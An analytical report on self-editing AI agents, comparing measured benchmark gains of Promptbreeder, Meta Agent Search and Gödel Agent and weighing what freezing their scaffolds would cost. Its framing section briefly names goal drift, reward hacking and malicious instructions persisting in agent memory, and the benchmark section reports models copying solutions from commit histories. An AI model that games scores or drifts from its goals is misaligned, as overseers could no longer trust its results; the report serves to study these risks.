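# Self-editing AI agents: how large their measured gains are and what freezing their scaffolds would cost

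## What self-editing agents are and how their gains are measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, in which it reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses what to do next. The model itself keeps nothing between calls and cannot access files. Ordinary software assembles the text that the model reads, executes the commands that it writes and stops the process at the end. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further or by rewriting the software and leaving the model unchanged, and a self-editing agent rewrites that software itself.

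The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of the language model and Σ is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. In the systems this report covers, θ never changes. The model with its fixed weights is called the *base model*, and Σ is called the *scaffold* (many engineers say "harness"). One round of self-editing changes (θ, Σₜ) to (θ, Σₜ₊₁). The agent runs and produces a signal about its own work, such as a list of failed tasks or a proposed patch, and the system then commits a change to Σ.

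An agent's working state also changes without self-editing, as the conversation grows and plans shift. The survey excludes this temporary state from Σ and counts only changes meant to outlast the task. That criterion is too strict because it leaves out agents that write a tool at step ten of a task, call it at step forty and discard it at the end. *Self-editing* therefore means that an agent changes its own scaffold and the change persists beyond the current step.

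### Four edits to a small coding agent

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, began their experiments with a small agent that receives a code repository and a problem description and must produce a patch. It has two tools. One runs a shell command for up to 120 seconds. The other displays a file, creates a file, or replaces the entire contents of an existing file, but cannot edit individual lines. The prompt states the task and adds five requirements, including keeping patches small and checking the final changes before finishing. Each task starts a fresh process, so the agent carries nothing over from the last one.

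An edit to the prompt changes these instructions, for example by adding a sixth requirement that the agent reproduce the bug before changing the code.

One edit from the experiments changed the shell tool. The original tool did not report a command's exit code, the number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. In a local check with a three-second limit, it also timed out on a command that printed 100,000 lines. After the edit, the tool returned all the lines and the correct exit code.

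A later edit in the same run changed the control code, adding a stage after the solving stage in which the program sends the finished patch back to the model for review. On one task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent used this review to delete three leftover database files, with 15,710 lines of text, from its patch. The patch then passed, but nobody had scored the version without the review, so it may have passed anyway.

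This agent has no long-term memory, so a memory edit would have to create one, such as a file of notes on how each project runs its tests. The agent would read the file before its next task.

All four edits leave the weights θ unchanged, and a developer can undo any of them by restoring an old file. Changes to the weights are harder to reverse because, as Ren and colleagues note in their survey, a regression absorbed into a model during training is difficult to trace.

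### Who edits, and when

The phrase "self-improving agent" covers three arrangements that differ in who does the editing and at what time.

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a method by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, a *meta-agent* (an agent that designs or modifies other agents) writes candidate agents and uses their benchmark scores to write better ones. Humans designed the meta-agent and it does not change, so the method is not strictly self-editing.

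An agent can also rewrite itself during development. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents modify their own code in isolated test environments and deployed none of the resulting agents in real development work. This method and the meta-agent are both forms of *developer-time search*, in which developers run an automated search for a better scaffold before release and can check the result.

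In the remaining arrangement, *runtime self-editing*, the agent changes its scaffold while in service, without a new release. The survey lists this kind of adaptation among its future directions, describing agents that update their memory and request routing as they work. It warns that such local patches could gradually reduce overall performance.

*Freezing* means fixing the scaffold at release so that the agent cannot change it in service. It rules out only self-editing in service. A developer may still search for two weeks, inspect the winning scaffold and release it frozen, keeping whatever the search found. The loss from freezing is therefore what the agent would have gained by further editing in service, beyond what its developers could have found and shipped, rather than the gain it makes by rewriting itself in a laboratory. Also banning search during development would increase the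 loss.

The reason for such rules is that an agent that can rewrite its own instructions may drift from the goals it was given. The survey names both goal drift and reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended work. It also describes how an attack can become permanent when the agent copies a malicious instruction, which would normally vanish with the task, into its memory or tools. Zhang and colleagues add that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated selection on it could amplify misaligned behaviour over the generations. Neither group asks for a ban. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that could halt the rest, and the survey recommends checking every edit before it takes effect. Freezing is blunter than these measures and easier to verify. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much performance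 it gives up, which has to be measured.

### How researchers measure a gain

A measurement needs a starting agent, a benchmark and a rule for scoring. The benchmark is a set of tasks, and the success rate is the share of them that the agent solves. If S(θ, Σ) is the success rate of a base model θ in a scaffold Σ, then

gain = S(θ, Σ_new) − S(θ, Σ_start),

with the same base model and the same tasks in both terms. The unit is the percentage point: a rise from 20% to 50% is a gain of 30 points.

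A search that scores every candidate on the same 60 problems can find edits that help on those problems and few others, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A *held-out test* uses tasks that played no part in producing or choosing the agent. *Transfer* is the gain that remains when the scaffold is run on another benchmark or with another base model.

Small task sets also add uncertainty. For n independent tasks and a true success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 6 percentage points for 60 tasks and a 60% rate. Testing two agents on the same tasks allows a more precise comparison than this figure suggests, but in a set of 50 tasks, one extra success still raises the measured rate by two percentage points.

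### The benchmarks and their faults

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from three public benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue text and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Many of the original problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

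The review missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the full set, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description doesn't mention. One task's tests, for example, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality beyond what the description covers. One task from the SymPy mathematics library describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

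OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning signs that models had seen the problems in training. It found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a note from the Center for AI Safety. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and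 withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark only months after making it. Overly strict tests and missing requirements turned up again, along with misleading descriptions and tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass.

Unlike the other faults, the last one raises scores. Scores must be inflated to some extent. OpenAI puts the best result on the public tasks at 80.3%, and if 30% of those tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks, passed through thin tests, lucky guesses or memory. Copying can also raise scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

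These faults probably distort a comparison of two scaffolds less than a ranking of models, because both scaffolds face the same bad tests and draw on the same memorised fixes. But the faults do not cancel out, because a search that keeps whatever raises the score would also keep an edit that makes the agent look up the answer in the commit history.

Polyglot, the remaining benchmark, consists of 225 exercises from the programming site Exercism in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The developer of Aider, an open-source coding assistant, assembled it. Most exercises require a solution in a single file, so they test less of an agent's ability to navigate a large project. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because they thought it less likely than SWE-bench to appear in training data. On the public leaderboard, an agent gets a second try after seeing test results, but Zhang and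 colleagues allow only one attempt. Their scores are therefore not comparable with the leaderboard's. Neither of OpenAI's audits covered Polyglot.

### Three questions for every reported gain

A reported gain is little help in estimating how much would be lost under a restriction unless we also know how strong the starting agent was, what the search cost, and whether the gain held up on new tasks or with a new base model.

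Starting agents in this literature are often deliberately weak. Zhang and colleagues kept theirs minimal so that any improvement would be easy to see, and an agent that can only replace whole files leaves obvious repairs to make. In one coding run that Ren and colleagues traced step by step, the first accepted update raised the success rate on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four further updates added 5.0 points in total. A team with a well-built scaffold has probably already made many of the early repairs by hand, and would lose much less by going without self-editing.

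The cost of a search matters because the same money could have paid for, for example, more attempts at each task with the original agent. In the same experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent, needed 800 task attempts and about 16 hours to improve the small agent described above. This cost roughly $30 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive base model, and about $90 with Qwen-3.7-Plus.

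A new base model can make an edit worthless. One edit in these experiments fixed the code that parses the model's tool calls so that it accepted several kinds of malformed calls, which doesn't help a base model that always writes its calls correctly.

Gains can shrink just as much on new tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained an average of 28.3 points over three runs on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that had guided its search. The researchers then froze the resulting agents and tested them on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot, where they gained 1.3 and 0.7 points, less than one task in each set. The edits may still help on other SWE-bench Pro tasks, which differ in kind from those in both test sets, but the experiment held none back, so it cannot show how much of the 28.3-point gain would carry over to them.

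## Promptbreeder: prompts that evolve

The prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to edit automatically, because it is plain text and a language model can rewrite it. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a system built at Google DeepMind, evolves a population of prompts for a fixed base model. It scores the prompts on training questions and generates new ones from those that score higher. It also evolves the instructions for rewriting prompts, which is why the researchers call it self-referential. The scoring rule and the control code stay as people wrote them.

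### One prompt through one generation

Each member of the population, called a unit, has two *task prompts* and one *mutation prompt*. To answer a question, the model reads it with the first task prompt and writes up to 30 tokens of working (roughly 20 words). It then reads that working with the second task prompt and writes a final answer of at most five tokens. The mutation prompt is an instruction for rewriting task prompts, such as a request to explain the instruction as if to a child, and is not used to answer questions. In a few-shot version, the unit also includes two or three worked examples that led to correct answers.

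For GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, the only task-specific human input is a one-sentence instruction to solve the problem and give the answer as a numeral. To create 50 different units, the program combines this instruction with a mutation prompt and a "thinking style", both drawn at random from hand-written lists, and has the model write a variant. One of the resulting prompts was an instruction to draw a picture of the situation, and another read "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

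A unit's score is its accuracy on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. In each generation, the program pairs the units at random and replaces the lower scorer in each pair with a mutated copy of the higher scorer.

Suppose that unit A's first task prompt tells the model to break the problem into smaller parts, and unit B's is the one that forbids words. A answers 70 of its 100 questions correctly and B answers 55 (these scores are invented). The program copies A into B's place and draws one of nine mutation operators, all equally likely. The plainest operator puts A's mutation prompt M in front of its task prompt P and takes the model's continuation as the new task prompt:

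P′ = LLM(M + P).

If M is an instruction to write a version simple enough for a child, P′ might be an instruction to split the problem into small steps and solve them one at a time.

The program might instead draw an operator called first-order hypermutation, which rewrites the mutation prompt before using it. A fixed instruction H, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", goes in front of M, so that

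M′ = LLM(H + M),

and the program applies M′ to P at once. The child keeps M′ and faces a new opponent in the next generation. Mutation prompts never receive a score of their own, so a good one spreads only if the task prompts beside it win.

The remaining operators mostly differ in what they show the model. One leaves out the existing prompt, asks for a list of 100 hints about the problem and keeps the first. Others give the model a list of prompts to continue, taken from the current population or from past winners in the unit's ancestry. A second kind of hypermutation has the model write a new mutation prompt from the task description and a random thinking style. The "Lamarckian" operator, named after the theory that organisms pass on traits acquired during life, shows the model some correct workings and has it guess the instruction that produced them. The program also sometimes swaps in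 a task prompt from another unit, and in the few-shot version it reshuffles the worked examples.

A run typically lasted 20 to 30 generations and included 1,000 to 2,000 scorings. Each scoring used 100 questions, so a run required 100,000 to 200,000 answers, each needing two model calls. The researchers then tested the run's highest-scoring unit on held-out questions, because a training score from 100 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points at 80% accuracy.

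### Results on PaLM 2-L

The base model was PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. The hand-written baselines were two versions of Plan-and-Solve, a prompt that tells the model to plan before solving the problem. The automatic baselines were Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in which a model generates and selects prompts, and OPRO, which varies prompts with a single fixed instruction. OPRO has a score only on GSM8K. The table gives percent accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt, and Promptbreeder's lead in percentage points over the best baseline on each benchmark.

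| Benchmark | Better Plan-and-Solve prompt | Better automatic baseline | Promptbreeder | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 97.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 2.0 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 94.7 | 82.2 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 74.4 | 72.2 | 87.8 | 13.4 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 86.3 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 3.9 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 40.2 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 60.5 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 3.7 |
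| StrategyQA (common sense) | 50.1 | 38.4 | 71.8 | 21.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 77.9 | 67.3 | 85.4 | 7.5 |

The average lead is 8.8 points, but the widest leads are partly due to weak baselines. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions, so guessing gets about half of them right. A score of 38.4% probably means that the model often failed to give a usable yes or no, which Promptbreeder's evolved prompt explicitly requests at the end. The APE prompt came from a search on MultiArith and GSM8K, and the researchers reused it on the other six benchmarks, while Promptbreeder ran a new search for each benchmark. The fairest comparison is GSM8K, because APE and OPRO both had prompts tuned for it. Promptbreeder led APE by 6.0 points and OPRO by 3.7 on that benchmark.

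These leads don't measure gains over the starting prompt, because the paper's table omits the starting prompt's score. The paper does give a starting score for ETHOS, a hate-speech classification dataset. The one-sentence starting description scored 80%, and two long evolved prompts, with criteria for hate speech and an instruction to consider the context, scored 89%, a gain of nine points.

Some of the winning prompts make little sense as advice. The best one for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. On AddSub, the second task prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The description for CommonsenseQA wrongly called its questions math word problems, and the evolved prompts kept the error and still beat every baseline. There's no obvious reason to expect such prompts to have the same effect on another model as they do on PaLM 2-L.

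Adding worked examples raised the StrategyQA score further, to 80.2%, but left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 83.5%. When examples were included, the task prompts often became nonsensical, and Fernando and colleagues concluded that the examples mattered more than the task prompts.

### How much the self-referential part adds

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time on the arithmetic benchmarks, using a population of ten and 200 scorings. Nearly every removal hurt performance, and the most harmful was starting all units from the original task description instead of varied rewrites of it. The tests do not show how many points each removal lost, because they measured how often the reduced system scored above or below the full one at the same stage.

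On ETHOS, the full Promptbreeder system reached 81.6% when given only the description "Solve the Problem". The score fell to 68.7% when the researchers removed three parts together: the rewriting of mutation prompts, the random choice of initial mutation prompts and the varied rewrites of the task description at the start. Restoring the rewriting of mutation prompts, the most strictly self-referential part, added 1.7 points. Restoring the random mutation prompts then added 3.3 points, and the varied task descriptions added the remaining 7.9. A different order of restoration could give a different split.

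The 12.9 points can't be expressed as a share of the total gain because the researchers give no score for "Solve the Problem" before evolution. The three parts would account for about 40% of the gain if that prompt had scored 50%, and nearly 80% if it had scored 65%.

Removing only the Lamarckian operator lowered the score more, to 64.6%. This is understandable, since the description doesn't mention hate speech and the model has to infer the task from correct workings. On GSM8K, where the description was clear, this operator's children outscored their parents only 6.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any operator.

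The highest rate on GSM8K was 42%, for the hypermutation that writes a new mutation prompt from scratch, compared with 23% for the version that improves an existing one. Fernando and colleagues cite these rates as evidence that hypermutation matters, but the evidence is weak. Each score is based on only 100 questions, so a child no better than its parent will often outscore it by luck. The system did find some new mutation prompts, but the best ones were largely those that people had supplied. In the list of the most successful evolved mutation prompts, the first matches the human-written fixed instruction H except for one letter and a colon, and the third closely matches an entry in the hand-written starting list.

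### Whether optimized prompts still help stronger models

Promptbreeder's arithmetic scores are now of historical interest. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) counts GSM8K among the benchmarks that researchers treat as saturated. Researchers blame the remaining errors on faulty labels, although some are real model failures. MultiArith and SingleEq left little room for improvement even in 2023. Khan's *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scores 96.36% on GSM8K with a plain request to think step by step. That is about 12 points higher than Promptbreeder's result, and it required no prompt search.

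Khan also tried a stricter hand-written prompt that forbade outside knowledge and common sense. On 100 problems it raised GPT-4o from 93% to 97%, partly by stopping the model from adjusting for absent party guests when the problem already accounted for them. On the full benchmark it lowered GPT-5 to 94.00%. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one independent researcher who ran each problem once and whose label for the GPT-5 version has a date before that model's release. But it illustrates how a rule that corrects one model's mistakes can lower a better model's accuracy.

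*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of six prompt optimizers on eight models. One of the optimizers is GEPA, which revises prompts using written feedback on failures. The search used 559 chess puzzles and the test used another 559. Each model started from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

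| Base model | Starting prompt | Best of six optimizers | Change in points | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 | +0.06 | no |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 | +2.03 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 | +1.97 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 | +0.65 | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 | +1.79 | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 | +7.57 | yes |
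| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.72 | 0 | no |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 | +0.84 | no |

Neither the two models with the best starting scores nor the weakest model gained significantly, so the gains did not shrink steadily as models got stronger. One optimizer lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 8.5 points. Choosing the best of six methods by their test scores adds some selection noise. DeepSeek's result depends on a single optimizer, and the significance tests did not correct for the number of comparisons. Luna and Muse Spark write long workings before each move, which may leave less for a prompt to add. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model in the study, only helped write prompts for the others, so the experiment does not show whether it would have gained.

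In other studies, prompt optimization has clearly improved strong models. *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports substantial gains in extracting events from text for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length. In *GFlowPO* (2026), optimized prompts raised GPT-4.1 from 71.2% to 77.5% on six reasoning tasks, chosen because the model did not already score near 100% on them. *TRPrompt* (2025) found smaller gains on GSM8K, where its model did well without any prompt, than on harder mathematics. Gains seem to depend more on how much room a task leaves for improvement than on how strong the model is.

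Part of the gain can disappear on new questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts improved accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the questions that guided the search and 5.2 points on held-out ones.

Changing the base model is a harder test. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), prompts tuned on GPT-3.5-turbo still gave gains of 1.3% to 3.3% on GPT-4o. In the chess study, moving prompts between models helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. The prompt behind Flash Lite's 7.57-point gain made five of the seven other models worse. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt tuned for Gemini cut the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 50.74 to 23.64 on a 100-point scale.

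A Promptbreeder search produces a fixed text made up of two short prompts and sometimes a few examples. All its test scores come from prompts that had stopped evolving, so developers could freeze the winning text for release and keep the whole measured gain. They would need to retest it when they changed the base model, and perhaps repeat the search before the next release. This work is cheap for small tasks. Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on 141 optimization runs and 24 baseline tests, or roughly $5 each.

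## Meta Agent Search and Gödel Agent on the same tests

Promptbreeder can change an agent's instructions to its base model, but it cannot add a step to the control code, such as a vote among several answers. Two systems from 2024 search over code and can change both the instructions and the control code. In Meta Agent Search, a fixed meta-agent writes new agents. Gödel Agent rewrites itself, including the code that does the rewriting. Both teams used the same four benchmarks and the same base model, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much self-reference adds.

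### How Meta Agent Search designs an agent

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave their meta-agent a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python that handles model calls and prompt formatting. The meta-agent defines a new agent by writing one function that takes a question and returns an answer. The function can call the base model many times with different prompts, loop over the calls and compare the results.

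The search keeps an archive of agents and their scores, which at first holds only hand-designed agents. In each iteration, GPT-4o reads the whole archive and follows a prompt to design an "interestingly new" agent. It writes its reasoning, a name and the code, then revises the draft twice, checking for novelty and common programming mistakes. The program runs the new agent on validation questions, which are separate from the held-out test. If the code crashes, GPT-4o can try to repair it up to five times. The agent then enters the archive with its score, even if the score is poor.

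One search produced an agent for ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The agent has GPT-3.5 write five programs and keeps those that solve at least one of the puzzle's examples. It then prompts for human-like feedback on each remaining program and, in three separate calls, for the views of experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity. GPT-3.5 revises each program three times using this feedback, and a final call produces an answer from the three best programs. A single puzzle can take 41 model calls.

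Hu and colleagues trace this feedback system to ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, and present it as an example of the archive supplying stepping stones. The published code casts doubt on that account. It removes repetition by putting all the words of the feedback into a Python set, which discards their order, so the model that revises the program receives a jumble of words. The agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. That lead probably comes more from writing several programs and checking them against the examples than from the experts' advice. The lead is also uncertain because the test had only 60 puzzles, the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers picked their top agents by their scores on those same puzzles.

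### How Gödel Agent rewrites itself

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Gödel Agent relies on validation scores instead of proofs. In their survey, Ren and colleagues place it in the same line of work as the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, which came later.

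Let π be the code that answers questions, I the code that improves π, and r the validation score. With a fixed designer, each round computes

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ),

and I stays the same throughout. In Gödel Agent, the improving code is also part of the output:

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

where g is a goal written in plain language. Both π and I belong to the scaffold.

Gödel Agent edits itself by *monkey patching*, which means replacing functions in the memory of a running program without restarting it. In each round, GPT-4o chooses whether to read the agent's current code, score it on the validation questions, overwrite part of it, or start another round. The main function starts each new round by calling itself, so the next round runs the new code. To help the agent, the developers added a step for reasoning before acting, error messages that carry over to the next round, and tools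 for running code and calling a language model.

In the goal prompt for Gödel Agent, Yin and colleagues recommend three techniques that people had already developed (debate between models, step-back abstraction and role assignment), even though they describe the system as free of human design priors. They made six independent runs per benchmark. Each run began from a simple chain-of-thought agent, which reasons step by step before answering, and lasted at most 30 rounds.

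As with Promptbreeder, both teams tested finished agents, so freezing their scaffolds would not have reduced the measured gains. Hu and colleagues mention learning after deployment only as future work.

### The shared benchmark results

DROP tests reading comprehension with questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Its F1 score measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a 100-point scale. MGSM has grade-school math word problems in several languages. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

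Hu and colleagues compared their search with seven hand-designed agents. Chain-of-thought makes one model call. Self-consistency samples five chain-of-thought answers and combines them by majority vote or with a further call. Self-Refine has the model critique and revise its answer up to five times, stopping early if the answer passes the critique. In LLM Debate, copies of the model with different roles debate for two rounds. Step-back Abstraction first prompts the model for the principles behind the question. Quality-Diversity combines different answers collected over three rounds, and Role Assignment has the model pick an expert role from a fixed list before answering. Hu and colleagues also ran OPRO, the prompt optimizer that Promptbreeder narrowly beat on GSM8K.

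Every agent in the table answers with GPT-3.5. Meta Agent Search and Gödel Agent use GPT-4o for design. DROP scores are F1 and the others are percent correct, with 95% confidence intervals. The costs are the teams' estimates for one run.

| Agent | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 65.4 ± 3.3 | 29.2 ± 3.1 | none |
| Self-consistency | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 3.1 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 30.5 ± 3.2 | none |
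| Self-Refine | 59.2 ± 0.9 | 27.5 ± 3.1 | 63.5 ± 3.4 | 31.6 ± 3.2 | none |
| LLM Debate | 60.6 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 65.6 ± 3.3 | 31.4 ± 3.2 | none |
| Step-back Abstraction | 60.4 ± 1.0 | 31.1 ± 3.2 | 65.1 ± 3.3 | 26.9 ± 3.0 | none |
| Quality-Diversity | 61.8 ± 0.9 | 23.8 ± 3.0 | 65.1 ± 3.3 | 30.2 ± 3.1 | none |
| Role Assignment | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 30.1 ± 3.2 | 64.5 ± 3.3 | 31.1 ± 3.1 | none |
| OPRO (prompts only) | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 | not given |
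| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | about $300 |
| Gödel Agent | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 70.9 ± 3.1 | 34.9 ± 3.3 | about $15 |
| *Test questions* | 800 | 800 | 800 | 166, five times each | |

Meta Agent Search beat the best hand-designed agent by 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM. It beat OPRO by 10.3 points on DROP and 22.8 on MGSM. Its leads over the hand-designed agents on MMLU and GPQA were under four points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge that many of these questions required, and no arrangement of prompts and votes can supply it. This explanation would fit the GPQA results, where every agent scored within ten points of random guessing.

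Gödel Agent scored higher than Meta Agent Search on all four benchmarks, but only its 10.8-point lead on MGSM was large, and the confidence intervals there don't overlap. Its 1.5-point lead on DROP may well be real too, since the intervals overlap by only 0.1 points. Its leads of 1.3 points on MMLU and 0.3 on GPQA are well within the margin of error.

The cost estimates are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues' $300 includes the final evaluation, and most of it paid for GPT-3.5 calls to test the candidates. Gödel Agent's $15 appears to cover one run of 30 rounds, so six runs would cost about $90, which is still cheaper.

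### Whether self-reference explains the lead

The intervals in the table reflect the limited number of test questions but not chance variation between searches. Yin and colleagues copied Meta Agent Search's scores from the earlier paper and did not run the two systems side by side. That paper also reports a search that began with an empty archive, which scored 67.5 ± 3.3 on MGSM, 14.1 points above the standard version and 3.3 above Gödel Agent. On the other benchmarks, the empty start lowered the score by 1.1 to 5.5 points. On MGSM, changing a fixed designer's starting archive was thus enough to erase the one large advantage of self-reference.

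El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated Meta Agent Search three times on each benchmark, with the same models and 30 iterations. They also tried a version in which the meta-agent was given only the seven hand-designed agents and none of its own previous designs. The table shows each search's lead over the best hand-designed agent, in points.

| Benchmark | Hu and colleagues | El and colleagues, full archive | El and colleagues, previous designs ignored |
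|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 13.6 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| MGSM | 14.4 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| MMLU | 3.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| GPQA | 3.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 8.7 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

The repeat used at most 200 test questions per benchmark, and its average lead was well under half the original. Its leads were measured against the hand-designed agent selected by training score, while the original leads were measured against the one with the highest test score. That is a harder standard, which should have made the original leads smaller.

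The search worked better when the meta-agent ignored previous designs than when it read all of them. A third version, which showed the meta-agent only the seven best agents so far, averaged 55.2, against 55.9 for the version that ignored previous designs. The archive of previous designs seems to have contributed little, and most of the gain probably came from writing 30 different agents and keeping the best.

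Yin and colleagues ran their own control, taking 30 independent samples with the prompts from Gödel Agent's starting policy. Accuracy on MGSM stayed at about 30%, while a Gödel Agent run reached a much higher accuracy. This suggests that repeating the starting approach does not help, but 30 independently designed agents would have been a harder comparison.

The agent that Gödel Agent found for MGSM is surprisingly simple. It asks GPT-3.5 for five solutions, tells it to verify each step and give an integer, and returns the most common answer. The self-consistency baseline also combines five answers, yet it scored 28.2%, 36 points lower. Because the two procedures are so similar, the gap suggests a difference in the prompt wording, the answer format or the way each team's code reads the answers. In one recorded analysis, Gödel Agent describes a solver that made a single model call and required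 an integer answer. It scored 45% on the validation questions, already 17 points above the chain-of-thought baseline's test score.

Most of its other agents also take a vote among five answers. The GPQA agent samples its five answers at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same response every time, so voting can do little to improve the answer. The MMLU agent includes a worked example made of placeholder Latin, with "Lorem" as the correct answer.

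The MGSM result also depended on components that people built. Without the reasoning step, Gödel Agent's score fell from 64.2% to 50.8%, and without error handling it fell to 49.4%, both below Meta Agent Search's score. Removing the code-running tool lowered the score by 7.1 points, and removing the model-calling tool lowered it by 3.8. The researchers report no run of the same agent with its rewriting code locked, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of self-reference.

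Greater freedom to change code does not guarantee better agents. Other researchers have rerun Meta Agent Search to compare it with their own methods. One of these is *AFlow* (2024), a more restricted search that assembles agents from ready-made operations. In its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed Meta Agent Search's agents over 30 rounds and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. Two later papers put AFlow well ahead. *A²Flow* (2025) reports averages of 79.6 for AFlow and 67.2 for Meta Agent Search over six benchmarks, and *HierFlow* (2026) reports 77.0 and 69.7 over five. All these figures come from papers proposing rival methods, and they disagree on details. On the programming benchmark MBPP, for example, Meta Agent Search scores 53.4 in one paper and 68.0 in the other.

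### Failed and harmful edits

Yin and colleagues ran 100 optimization trials on MGSM to see how often Gödel Agent damaged itself. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of them. In 14%, the final agent performed worse than the initial one. Another 4% ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed for further edits. A fixed meta-agent cannot fail this way because its candidates have no access to the search program.

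A single edit can badly damage an agent. In the sixth round of one MGSM run, an edit replaced the agent's language model with a keyword parser. The parser added up all the numbers in a question if it contained the English words "sum" or "total", and answered zero if it recognised no keyword. It probably could not have solved many multi-step problems, especially those in Japanese. By the fourteenth round, the agent was calling GPT-3.5 again. Such temporary damage matters little in a laboratory, where developers can discard the bad versions, but an agent that edited itself in service would use them to answer users.

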